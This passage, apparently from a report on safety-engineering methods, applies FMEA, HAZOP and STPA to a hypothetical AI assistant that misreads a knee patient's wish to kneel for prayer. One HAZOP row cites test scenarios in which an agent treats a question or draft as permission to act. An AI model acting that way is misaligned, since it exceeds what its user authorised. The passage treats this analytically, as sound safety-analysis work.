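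Very different failures can also have the same RPN. If the team gave row 6, the near-tie that the screen hides, a 6 on every scale, its RPN would be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, the same as for kneeling. A manager who looked only at the RPNs would treat a moderate problem with the screen as equal to a rare, hard-to-detect error that could make someone lose her way of praying.

After scoring, the team chooses actions and scores the rows again. In an example from Perreault and colleagues, a design change takes a failure from 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 to 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. Severity stays at 10 because a team scores it on the assumption that the failure happens. For the kneeling row, the designers could have the assistant ask every patient what she does on her knees. If that lowered occurrence from 3 to 1, the RPN would fall to 72. They could instead have the assistant show its assumptions next to the recommendation,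 so that the patient can read "kneeling matters little to you" and object. If that change alone lowered detection from 9 to 4, the RPN would fall to 96.

Analysts can disagree about which score an action should change. Suppose the assistant first fills in the typical value for kneeling, then asks her about it and corrects the entry before ranking the treatments. One analyst would say the failure occurred and the assistant detected it, and another would say it never occurred. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same confusion in radiotherapy, where teams disagree about when an error counts as detected in time.

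The worksheet stays open after the team has agreed on an action. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper on the car industry's current version of the method, includes responsibilities, deadlines and confirmation that the action worked. For the question about kneeling, the team would confirm this by talking to some patients at length and comparing what they say with their user models. A log showing that the assistant asked the question would not be enough.

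### Why critics reject the multiplication

More careful scoring would only partly help, because the formula itself is suspect. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that the three scores are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 7, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. Adding scores makes sense only if the levels are equally spaced. Multiplying them also requires a true zero, which the Fahrenheit scale lacks, so 80°F is not twice as hot as 40°F.

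Suppose the team relabels the top three severity levels in the knee worksheet, so that 8, 9 and 10 become 10, 12 and 14. Every judgement stays in the same order, but the kneeling row now scores 10 × 3 × 9 = 270 and moves from second place to first. The original ranking therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of labels.

Wheeler also finds that the 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, some of which cover as many as 24 combinations. By the car industry's criteria, an RPN of 360 can belong to a dangerous fault that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being caught at the design stage. The same RPN can belong to a fit-and-finish fault that is equally common and impossible to catch at that stage. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* describes the method as well documented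 and easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

Several alternatives rank failures without multiplying the scores. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks them from the team's qualitative ratings, without turning those ratings into numbers. Wheeler suggests writing the three scores side by side as a code, with severity first, and sorting the codes. He prefers five levels per scale but allows ten, numbered from 0 to 9. With that numbering, the kneeling row becomes 728, the refusal row 637 and the pain row 465. Kneeling comes first, and a one-point change in the refusal's detection score no longer affects the order.

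The code also has a weakness, which a reader of Wheeler's column pointed out by comparing 799 with 811. A failure coded 811 ranks higher because it is slightly more severe, although one coded 799 is far more common and far harder to detect.

The car industry dropped the RPN in 2019, when its American trade body, AIAG, and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced it with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three scores in a table and reads off one of three priorities (Bioprocess Online, *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*). Quality Digest (2020) reports that the tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and shows why with two failures that both have an RPN of 240. One (10 × 8 × 3) can kill a customer if it escapes the checks, while the other (3 × 8 × 10) can at worst cause a minor annoyance.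 The older method handled such cases with a separate rule that required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

The engineering body SAE International had already put less emphasis on RPN thresholds in an earlier standard, and SAE International (2021) added the action priority method. For the knee assistant, a table that favours severity is an improvement, because a common but mild error is less likely to push a rare and serious one down the list. But the team still has to supply the three scores, and the table cannot correct a bad guess about how often an error occurs.

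Some teams still use the RPN but draw weaker conclusions from it. Emert and colleagues use it to compare three ways of checking proton therapy plans. Their experts scored 44 failure modes across 20 steps, first with no patient-specific checks and then with each kind of check. Total scores fell by 40.3% with checks based on the machine's log files, 34.7% with measurements and 8.5% with an independent calculation of the dose. Emert and colleagues do not treat these percentages as reductions in real risk. They accept the standard objections to the RPN and cite a study in which RPNs varied by an order of magnitude, even among experienced assessors. But they argue that the same experts used the same scales throughout, so the overall pattern of change is informative even if a single RPN isn't.

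A team could use the knee worksheet in the same way. Its three rows add up to 650. If the assistant asks about kneeling and that row falls from 216 to 72, the total falls by 22%. With the relabelled severity scale, it would fall by 26%. The total falls whichever labels are used, but the size of the fall still depends on them. The team can therefore use the percentage to show that it expects the question to help, but not to choose between two actions with similar percentages.

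### Why detection is the hardest score

A misread preference is harder to detect than a badly made part, which a factory can measure against a drawing, or a missing signal, which an electrical test can find. When the assistant wrongly assumes that kneeling matters little, it still gives a sensible reason for its recommendation, such as that surgery offers the most pain relief, and that reason matches what the woman typed. Nothing on the screen mentions kneeling, so nothing prompts her to correct the assumption. The developer can see in the log that a user accepted the advice, but the log would look the same if the assistant had understood her.

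Detection also has to come in time. The woman will discover the problem when she tries to kneel after the operation, and she may blame the surgeon or her own knee before she thinks of the assistant she consulted months earlier. She can't report the misreading until she notices it. Practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said that, once a product has launched, they have no rigorous way to identify social and ethical risks unless users, the media or outside auditors report them.

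A cautious team might respond by giving every misreading a 9 for detection. Pain relief would then score 315, the refusal 252 and kneeling 216, so the mildest failure would rank first and the most severe last. With the same detection score in every row, the ranking depends only on severity times occurrence, and pain relief comes first because its occurrence score is high.

Testing detection directly would be better. The team could ask 50 volunteers to play patients, give each a card with an important wish that the assistant doesn't know about, and count how many notice that the advice ignores it. If only five did, that would support a score of 9. The true score could be worse, because volunteers who have just read their wish are probably more alert to it than a real patient in pain. The test would also cover only the kinds of wish the team thought to include.

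### What practitioners and clinicians found

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning: 11 as researchers, nine as analysts or advisers, eight as managers and two as engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then spent ten minutes discussing how the participant might apply it to a system they had assessed.

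The participants liked the structure of both methods. Many already ran exercises to imagine what could go wrong, and they thought FMEA's ordered steps would make these more systematic. They liked STPA for starting with stakeholders, their values and their possible losses, but expected it to take more training and more coordination between teams.

Participants had trouble with the first step of FMEA, which is to divide the system into functions. One research scientist said that a large model spreads its functions across its internal representations, so the boundaries between functions disappear. This is a problem for the knee worksheet too. Its six steps are neatly separate because the example is invented. In a real assistant, a single language model might infer the preferences, fill the gaps and rank the treatments all at once. The team could still write a row for each task, but it might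 have no way to tell which task had gone wrong. Participants suggested dividing a product by its intended uses, or the development process into stages such as data collection and training.

Participants found it easy to name failure modes but doubted that they could find them all. They also wanted the analysis to specify who suffers each effect. This would change the knee assistant's scores, because the kneeling error has a severity of 8 for this woman and perhaps 1 for a patient who stopped kneeling years ago. If a team averaged severity over all its users, the worksheet would barely reflect her loss.

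The study records first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, none of whom carried out a full analysis. It is decent evidence that practitioners in 2022 would have welcomed such methods, but it can't show that the methods find real problems. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study of eight participants that concluded existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

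More recently, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted FMECA, a version of FMEA that also rates how critical each failure is, to assess a language model's summaries of hospital stays. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines drew up 14 failure modes from the literature and brainstorming. They replaced the usual scales for occurrence, severity and detectability with five-point ones.

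The team then used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, to write 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers marked up the summaries independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" on which failure modes were present and "good" on severity and detectability. The reviewers gave the framework an average of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of a standard usability questionnaire.

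These results suggest that clinicians can learn to apply such a worksheet to generated text with reasonable consistency. However, they come from only four patients and do not show that the framework makes patients safer. The improvement could reflect clearer definitions or practice.

We learn much less about values from the study. If a summary seems to leave out a drug, two reviewers can check the same patient record. The knee assistant's record contains a refusal without a reason and nothing about prayer. Two reviewers could agree that a summary of it was accurate without learning that she prays on her knees. Their agreement would show how consistently they read the record, not how well it represents her. Work on clinical summaries in general has a similar focus. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews how researchers have judged such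 summaries on utility, failure, safety risks and bias, but does not treat patients' values as a separate category.

A study closer to the knee assistant's case would interview patients before the assistant advised them, withhold their answers from the reviewers, and test whether a worksheet helped the reviewers find the assistant's misreadings. It could take its scales and reviewer training from the clinical framework, but it would need the interviews as its reference standard.

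### When every step works as designed

FMEA is used to find steps that fail, but the knee assistant can misread the woman's values without any step failing. Suppose step 3 has no information about how much kneeling matters to her, so it uses the typical patient's value, as its specification requires. If the other five steps also follow their specifications, a tester who checked each step against its specification would pass all six, and the advice would still not account for her kneeling to pray.

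The worksheet has a row for kneeling only because step 3 is given a stricter requirement, that the value be true of this particular patient. An analyst can always rewrite a function this way, but then nobody can tell whether the step has succeeded without already knowing what the patient wants. The analyst would also have to think of kneeling before writing the row, and here the idea came from the story.

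CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency to using the method for responsible AI, warns that the analysis is limited by the team's expertise and can miss complex failures of the whole system. One such failure can occur without any faulty step. The woman assumes that the assistant would have mentioned kneeling if surgery affected it, while the assistant is designed to treat her silence as a sign that she doesn't mind.

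## HAZOP guide words: prompts for how an inferred preference can be wrong

When all six steps of the knee assistant meet their specifications, an FMEA team has no failed step to record. A HAZOP team instead starts with something the assistant has concluded about the woman and asks how that conclusion could differ from what she wants, whether or not a step failed.

The IEC's international standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), describes sessions in which a study leader takes the team through a design part by part. For the knee assistant, the team might be a designer, a surgeon, a physiotherapist and a few patients.

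The team first chooses an element, one part of the system, such as a pipe that feeds a reactor, and notes what the designers intended for each of its attributes. It combines each attribute with each guide word. MORE with temperature suggests the liquid arrives too hot, and REVERSE with flow suggests it runs back out of the reactor. The team asks whether each deviation is credible. If nothing could plausibly push the liquid backwards, the team notes this and moves on. Otherwise it fills in a row of the table, from causes to actions. For reverse flow, the existing safeguard might be a one-way valve.

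The standard lets a team take one attribute and run through all the guide words, or take one guide word and run through all the attributes. Its worked examples include an emergency plan and a procedure for sounding horns in a train yard, so engineers already use guide words on things other than pipes. IEC also warns that a HAZOP should add to codes of practice and past experience, not replace them. If the designers already know that knee patients care about kneeling, they should include a question about it without waiting for a guide word to prompt one.

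### Six attributes and nine guide words

Suppose the designers have done so, and the assistant now asks every patient what they do on their knees. The woman answers that she kneels to pray. Asking fixes the error in the FMEA worksheet, where the assistant never considered kneeling. But the assistant still has to turn her answer into an entry in its user model, and that entry is the element the HAZOP examines.

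The team compares the entry with the woman's informed wishes, established in a long interview before the assistant gives any advice. Six attributes describe the preference. They are proposed for this example and do not come from any standard.

| Attribute | What it describes | What the interview established |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What she wants | To go on praying on her knees |
| Strength | How much it counts against her other wants | More than some extra pain relief, less than being able to walk |
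| Scope | The situations it covers | Prayer, but not housework |
| Holder | Whose preference it is | Hers |
| Time | When it holds | Every day, now and after treatment |
| Certainty | How sure the assistant should be, given what she has said | Sure that she kneels to pray, unsure whether a chair would do |

The nine guide words come from the standard list, which Guiochet adapts slightly. His version has two more, BEFORE and AFTER, which concern the order of events.

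| Guide word | Usual meaning | Meaning for an inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intention is achieved | The user model has nothing here |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Too much of the attribute |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Too little of it |
| AS WELL AS | The intention is achieved, with additions | The right value with something extra mixed in |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention is achieved | The right value with something missing |
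| REVERSE | The logical opposite | The opposite of what she wants |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Something else in its place |
| EARLY | Sooner than expected by the clock | Too soon |
| LATE | Later than expected by the clock | Too late, or out of date |

Six attributes and nine guide words make 54 cells. Here are twelve of them, with invented causes and consequences.

| Attribute and guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
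|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, NO | Her answer leaves no entry | She typed it in a box that the assistant does not read | Surgery comes first, with no warning about kneeling | Hold back any recommendation until the entry exists |
| Content, PART OF | "Prays daily", without the kneeling | A summary shortened her answer | The assistant assumes that surgery cannot affect her prayers | Show her the entry |
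| Content, REVERSE | She would be glad to stop kneeling | She added that kneeling hurts | Losing the ability to kneel counts in favour of surgery | Show her the entry |
| Content, OTHER THAN | She wants a knee that bends further | The designers sort answers into standard clinical goals | Surgery scores well for bending, though kneeling may still hurt | Show her the entry |
| Strength, MORE | She would not give up kneeling for anything | The designers treat all religious practice as fixed | Surgery drops off the list even when she can hardly walk | Ask what would change her mind |
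| Strength, LESS | Kneeling counts as a pastime | The question listed prayer next to gardening | A little extra pain relief outweighs it | Ask her to rank it against pain relief |
| Scope, MORE | She needs to kneel for everything | The assistant stored "kneels daily" without the purpose | It rejects a kneeling pad that would do for prayer | Show her the entry |
| Holder, AS WELL AS | Her wish averaged with the typical patient's | The default stays in the calculation after she has answered | Kneeling gets a middling weight | Delete the default once she answers |
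| Holder, OTHER THAN | Her daughter's opinion | Her daughter types the answers | The advice suits the daughter | Ask who is typing |
| Time, LATE | A wish that she has since given up | The assistant asked once and never again | It steers her away from surgery although she now prays on a chair | Ask again before each recommendation |
| Certainty, MORE | A passing remark taken as settled | She wrote "I suppose I could use a chair" | The assistant stops asking about kneeling | Confirm the remark before using it |
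| Certainty, LESS | A clear answer taken as doubtful | The designers discount anything a patient says only once | It asks again at every visit, and she stops using it | Accept a plain statement |

Eleven of these twelve rows describe what can go wrong after she has answered and the assistant has made an entry. Some errors push the advice towards surgery and others push it away from surgery, so the designers can't correct for all of them by giving kneeling a higher weight. Showing her the entry would help with the errors in four rows, if she reads it.

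A deviation can look far-fetched until somebody finds a cause for it. For example, a system built to remove sources of pain could easily conclude that a woman who prays on her knees wants to stop kneeling if she mentions in the same message that kneeling hurts. The row about a passing remark has some outside support. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests for AI agents, includes a family of scenarios in which an agent takes a question, a draft or a conditional statement as permission to act. The scenarios show that people who design such tests find the error credible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

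### Empty cells, ambiguous cells and pairs

Some of the other 42 cells make no sense. For example, EARLY can't apply to HOLDER, the owner of the preference, because ownership isn't an event that can happen too soon. The team writes "no meaning" in the cell, so later readers can see that somebody considered it.

TIME with EARLY is harder, because two analysts could read it differently. One might take it to mean that the assistant acts on a wish the woman doesn't have yet. It knows that many patients get used to praying on a chair, so it treats her as if she already had. The other might think the assistant settles the entry too soon in the conversation, before telling her how doubtful kneeling is after the operation. The remedy for the first error is to stop using predicted wishes, and the remedy for the second is to give her the facts before asking.

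Guiochet acknowledges that analysts interpret guide words differently and thinks it hardly matters which word led to a hazard, as long as someone finds it. This is reasonable when the analysts work together, since they can record their different readings. If each works alone and fills in a cell with one reading, the worksheet looks finished and the team may never notice that another reading is missing.

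Each of the 54 cells also describes only one deviation. The cells form 54 × 53 / 2 = 1,431 pairs. Some pairs are contradictory, since the assistant can't give kneeling both too much weight and too little. Others are worse than either deviation alone. Suppose the assistant gives kneeling too little weight, and the safeguard is to ask the woman to rank kneeling against pain relief. If her daughter is typing, the daughter also answers this question, and the safeguard fails.

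At five minutes a cell, a team could examine the 54 single deviations in four and a half hours. The pairs would take about 119 hours, and other entries in the user model, such as her wish for less pain and her attitude to surgery, would add more. A team with limited time could examine only the pairs in which one deviation disables the safeguard against another. In the twelve rows above, it would start with the daughter, because several of the safeguards depend on the right person answering.

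### A robot that infers loneliness

The closest published case concerns a robot that guesses how its user feels. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) adapted HAZOP to look for ethical hazards in robots that help people at home. They tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot, in the University of Hertfordshire's robot research house. They assumed that Ari had three functions: reminding the user to take medication, suggesting stretching exercises after a long period without movement, and offering to set up a video call with a relative if it detects from the user's activity and facial expression that they may be lonely.

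EHAZOP has seven guide words: MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, IN ADDITION and NEVER. Participants apply them to the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy by asking "what if" questions. They might ask what would happen if the robot offered the call earlier than the user expects. The knee assistant's table has counterparts for most of these words, including NO for NEVER, REVERSE for OPPOSITE and AS WELL AS for IN ADDITION.

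The two methods differ in what counts as a deviation. EHAZOP compares the robot's behavior with what the user expects, while the knee assistant's table compares the user model with what the woman wants. If a patient wants software to consider her religion but expects it not to, ignoring her religion is a deviation only under the second method.

The five participants were the paper's authors, whose backgrounds included architecture, narrative analysis, ethics and assistive robotics. Three were in the house and two joined online. They recorded 21 ethical hazards and matched all but two to hazards in BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots.

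They called one of the two new hazards "erosion of confidence". In their scenario, Ari wrongly concludes from the user's face that something is missing from the user's social life, and offers a call. The user feels fine but trusts the robot, so they begin to wonder and may eventually accept that they are lonely. The other hazard, "lack of associative control", can arise even when Ari is right. Because Ari always offers company as a cure for a bad mood, the user may come to associate seeing people with feeling bad.

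The same thing could happen with the knee assistant. Suppose the woman refused surgery two years ago because nobody could look after her at home, but the assistant guesses that she was afraid. It then begins every recommendation with "since you are anxious about operations". After hearing this several times, she starts to believe it, and she agrees when the assistant asks whether she is anxious. Only a record of her earlier wishes would expose the error, as with any change the assistant itself causes.

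The knee assistant's table has no cell for erosion of confidence, because the table lists ways an entry can be wrong, and this hazard is an effect of a wrong entry on the person. A team would have to find it in the consequences column, by asking what happens when the woman hears the wrong entry read back to her as a fact. Showing her the entry, which is the safeguard in four of the twelve rows, carries the same risk. If she trusts the assistant, she might accept a false statement about herself.

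The 21 hazards have only 12 different names, because the participants counted a hazard again when it arose from a different function or in a different way. Privacy, for instance, appears for both the loneliness function and the exercise function. All 21 entries came from discussion. No user in the study lost confidence in their own feelings, so losing that confidence is a plausible hazard that still needs testing.

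Fifteen of the 21 entries came from MORE, five from OPPOSITE and one from LESS. The other four guide words produced no entries. Menon and colleagues ran out of time, so they discussed only some of the guide words and did not get to the medication reminder. MORE may have the most entries because it prompts more ideas or because the group spent longest on it. For the knee assistant, the lack of entries for NEVER is the biggest gap, because the original error was a preference that never entered the user model.

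Even erosion of confidence came from the guide word MORE. The participants took the word to cover cases in which the robot's function exceeds or overrides what the user expects, and through discussion they identified a wrong inference and its effect on the user. They found that they worked best when they could move freely between guide words without finishing one first. This suits a creative discussion but makes it harder to tell afterwards which combinations the group has covered. A study leader could let the conversation run and then check the table for cells the group had not discussed.

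### The second workshop

In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues added an eighth guide word, DIFFERENT, and ran a half-day workshop at a school in Hatfield. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 considered the same three functions with a smaller robot called Pepper. Time was short again, and the two groups between them covered only some of the guide words and functions.

Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. If this is an exact share of people, four, eight or twelve pupils answered, since no other number up to 13 gives 75%. The question used a scale from 0 to 5, so the percentage depends on which scores count as a yes. The pupils had dehumanisation, lack of privacy and "cultural flattening" in mind, so the 75% does not show that they found erosion of confidence hard to think of without guide words.

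People are also poor judges of what they would have missed, and once a hazard has come up in discussion, they can't check whether they would have thought of it alone. A better test would give two similar groups the same robot and the same amount of time, but give only one group the guide words. Someone who didn't know which group had the guide words could then compare their lists of hazards.

The third new hazard that Menon and colleagues report is cultural flattening. A robot keeps telling a user whose culture values stillness that it is time to move, and the user comes to believe that this is how people ought to live and gradually loses touch with their own customs. Both groups noticed that the robot's suggestions might clash with cultural practices such as silence or meditation. The pupils noticed it sooner, which the researchers partly attribute to who the pupils were. The groups also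 differed in age, size and robot, so the comparison only hints that who is on a team affects how soon it notices a hazard. If the user is a woman who prays on her knees, for example, a team that includes someone who does the same is likely to think of kneeling early, whatever guide words it uses.

The same project tried to make such sessions easier for people without technical training. In a companion method called CHAZOP, writers apply guide words to the plot, setting and characters of a text, aiming to produce clear descriptions of a robot. In the two workshops, however, the writers worked on their own fiction. The researchers plan to run both methods together later, so nobody yet knows whether texts improved this way would lead to better lists of hazards.

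### Earlier adaptations

Before EHAZOP, researchers had adapted guide words to robots and machine learning, mostly to find physical dangers. Guiochet combined HAZOP with UML, a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use to describe a system. The analyst applies guide words to parts of the diagrams, such as a condition that must hold before a task begins or a message between the user and the robot. The diagrams supply the elements and attributes, which removes some of the guesswork about what to examine.

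One condition for his robotic walker is that the battery has enough charge to help a patient stand up and sit down again. With the guide word NO, the charge is too low but the robot starts anyway and stops halfway, so the patient may fall. With OTHER THAN, the charge is fine but the robot registers it as low and doesn't start, which confuses the patient without endangering her. This second deviation resembles an assistant misreading a user's values, because the machine's estimate differs from the facts. However, a technician can check the robot's estimate by measuring the battery, and there is no such measurement for a user's values.

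Guiochet reports figures from three projects, each with a different analyst. The table adds up his counts for conditions and messages.

| System | Deviations considered | Deviations given an interpretation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm on a mobile base, for factories | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Robotic walker | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| Mobile robot that carries parts among factory workers | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

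Many deviations lead to only a few distinct hazards, and most of the work is deciding which deviations deserve attention. The analysts kept between 6% and 45% of them, depending on the study. The studies covered different systems and were done by different people (an engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student), so the figures can't show how much of the range comes from individual judgement. The study that kept the smallest share also found the most hazards. The workload was manageable, with each study taking less than half a month of one person's time.

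The guide words varied widely in usefulness. In the first factory project, the analyst could interpret all 95 deviations that came from applying OTHER THAN to conditions, but only 3 of the 39 that came from LATE. Dropping LATE to save time would still be a poor choice for the knee assistant, because an old refusal may no longer reflect what the woman wants.

Guiochet also compared the method with an earlier workshop on the walker, in which a safety analyst and robot experts had listed hazards without it. The guide words led to every hazard on the workshop's list and to some new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is stronger evidence than the pupils' answers because it compares two actual lists. But the comparison covers only one system, and the laboratory that developed the method did the study. Guiochet also attributes much of the result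 to having drawn every scenario of use, so the diagrams may have helped more than the guide words.

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), researchers in Bristol studied a robot that helps people put on jackets and shoes. They used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software, whose five guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. Commission means doing something that nobody asked for, and value means getting a detail wrong. They applied the words to each point in a flowchart of the robot's actions and reported 105 hazards from robot errors. That total is closer to the number of questions they considered than the number of dangers they found, because they numbered even the worksheet entries they marked as not applicable.

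Several entries concern misheard commands. Under the guide word "value", the robot misinterprets the user's words and looks for the wrong garment. Under "commission", it mistakes background noise for a request and starts the task. The analysts rated both as an "annoyance", the level below a trivial injury. They gave the highest rating to the robot picking up a garment without a request, because the user doesn't expect the arm to move.

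These ratings make sense on a scale of injury, but that scale would hide most of the knee assistant's errors. If the assistant confuses a wish to kneel with a wish for a knee that bends further, nobody is physically injured. A team that borrowed the worksheet would need to rate severity by what the person could lose, as the FMEA team did when it gave the kneeling error an 8.

The dressing study also argues that a single wrong guess is trivial, but repeated ones may annoy the user enough that they stop trusting the robot. It proposes a new guide word, "Periodically", for the effects of actions that the robot repeats, and gives the example of help so frequent that the user becomes dependent on it. A team using the same guide word would examine an assistant that tells the woman every week that most patients don't miss kneeling.

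A year later, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* extended the method to machine learning. It divides a system into three levels: the whole machine, the process of developing the model, and the model's internal layers. Its case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the top level, a failure to act could send the vehicle on an erratic path. At the development level, a "wrong label" means someone mislabelled a training image, which makes the model less accurate. The paper calls this a latent hazard because it does no harm until it affects what the vehicle does.

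To describe such errors, the researchers gave some old guide words new meanings and added others, including WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE and PERTURBED. PERTURBED refers to data that an attacker has altered. For the knee assistant, these words would mainly help fill in the causes column. Suppose the people who labelled its training data marked every refusal of surgery as a dislike of surgery. The assistant would then have learned the mistake before the woman used it, and a better question on her screen might not correct it.

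### No rule for choosing the words

All of these researchers chose their guide words by judgement. The dressing study used five, the first EHAZOP workshop used seven and the second used eight. Guiochet applied six to conditions, although the standard list he started from has eleven. He says no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the analyst's expertise. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* calls the selection "quite subjective" and notes that experts may reach the same cause through different guide words. Menon and colleagues say their own guide words need further scrutiny.

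In the walker study, the exact choice of guide words mattered mainly for rare hazards, because several words tended to lead to the same common hazard. The danger that the robot would unbalance the patient and make her fall came up 51 times in the analysis of conditions and 37 times in the analysis of messages, so the analyst could have dropped several guide words and still found it. But the danger that the robot would obstruct medical staff came up only once, and the analyst would have missed it without the one combination that led to it.

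The choice of attributes can matter even more. The six in the knee assistant's table omit the reason for a preference, although they look reasonable. This does little harm to the entry about kneeling, but it is the central problem with the old refusal. If the team adds "reason" as a seventh attribute, NO gives a refusal with no reason, and OTHER THAN gives a refusal that the assistant puts down to fear when the woman actually refused because she had nobody to look after her. The table grows to 63 cells, and at least two of the new ones are more useful than many of the original 54.

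The choice is less arbitrary if the attributes come from the system itself, as they do from Guiochet's diagrams. If the assistant stores each preference with a weight, a date and a source, those become the attributes. Two teams would then probably produce similar tables, but both would overlook anything the designers left out of the format, such as reasons, which the knee assistant has no field for.

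Guide words can also come from errors that people have already seen. Menon and colleagues plan to compare their guide words with words based on the known weaknesses of a system. For AI assistants, the silent defaults in the phone benchmark by Ning and colleagues suggest a word such as ASSUMED. Words chosen this way would work well for familiar errors, but they would do less to make people think of errors they have not seen, which is the purpose of guide words.

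A team could also test its choice of attributes with little effort by splitting into two groups, giving each a different set, and having both examine the same preference. Hazards that only one group found would show where the other group's set was weak. The team should write down the guide words and attributes it considered and dropped, so that a later reader can question the choice. Whether any set of guide words could be logically exhaustive is a separate problem.

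The team also has to choose which element to examine, and the guide words don't help with that choice. The table in this section examines a preference about kneeling because the designers had already decided to ask about kneeling. A team that had never thought of kneeling could only apply NO to the user model as a whole. The resulting deviation, "something she cares about is missing", is probably true of every patient and gives the designers no specific question to add.

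## STPA: the assistant and the user as a control loop

Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begin by listing what each person affected by the system could lose, whereas a HAZOP team begins by choosing an element of the system. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that could lead to them.

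### Turning values into losses

To find losses, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and translate each value into a loss. For the knee assistant, the result might look like this.

| Stakeholder | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Relief from pain | L1: She lives with pain that treatment would have relieved |
| Patient | Prayer | L2: She can no longer pray as she used to |
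| Patient | Her health | L3: Treatment injures her |
| Surgeon | Time for patients who want surgery | L4: Consultations go to people who would not choose an operation if informed |
| Developer | Users' trust | L5: Patients stop using the assistant |

The team then describes states of the whole system that could lead to these losses. One hazard (H1) is that the woman is choosing a treatment on advice that conflicts with her informed wishes. Another (H2) is that she is choosing without a fact that would change her mind. A hazard that named a component, such as "the user model leaves out kneeling", would be too narrow, because she would be in the same position if the assistant had a perfect user model but a wrong figure for how many patients can kneel. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For H2, the constraint is that she must have the facts that bear on her choice before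 she makes it.

Doshi and colleagues followed the same procedure for their calendar agent, then turned the results into rules that software can enforce. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. After turning values into losses, the analysts ask which behaviours could cause each loss and decide which losses are important enough to address. They may therefore drop a value that somebody named earlier.

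Their example leads to two requirements. Emails about a changed event must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about the change. Doshi and colleagues then make both precise enough for a program to check. Every detail of an event counts as private from anyone who isn't attending, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. After each change, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

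Doshi and colleagues tested these rules on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. They call these results preliminary and have not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

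They also chose a narrow agent because a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes precise safety requirements hard to state. The knee assistant is narrow in that it compares only three treatments, but a knee patient might care about a wide range of things.

### Drawing the loop

A control structure shows how a controller affects a controlled process through control actions and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions with a control algorithm, using a process model, which contains its beliefs about the process.

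| Controller | What it acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The assistant | Sets the default values, the questions and the scoring formula | Logs of accepted advice, complaints |
| Assistant | The woman's choice of treatment | Asks questions, recommends a treatment, repeats or drops a recommendation | Her messages and replies, her health record |
| Woman | Her own treatment | Starts exercises, asks for a referral, accepts or refuses an operation | Her pain, whether she can kneel, what the clinician tells her |
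| Clinician | Her knee | Examines it, offers or declines to operate | Scans, her account of her symptoms |

The user model is part of the assistant's process model, which also contains medical facts and a record of past advice. The scoring formula belongs to the control algorithm. These distinctions help an analyst tell a misreading of the user from other faults. For example, a wrong figure for kneeling after surgery is a flaw in the process model but not in the user model, and a formula that trades prayer against pain relief is a flaw in the control algorithm.

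The table also shows that the woman learns whether she can kneel after the operation, and the clinician may too, but the assistant and the developer don't find out unless she comes back to tell them.

For Leveson and Thomas, control does not imply obedience, so software can count as controlling a person who can ignore it. Air traffic controllers, for example, direct pilots, who can disobey when safety requires it. But Leveson and Thomas also link control to authority, and the woman has more authority over her treatment than the assistant does. *From Silos to Systems* describes a similar ambiguity in a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The system constrains doctors' decisions if the hospital requires them to use the warning, but the warning is only feedback if they can choose whether to use it.

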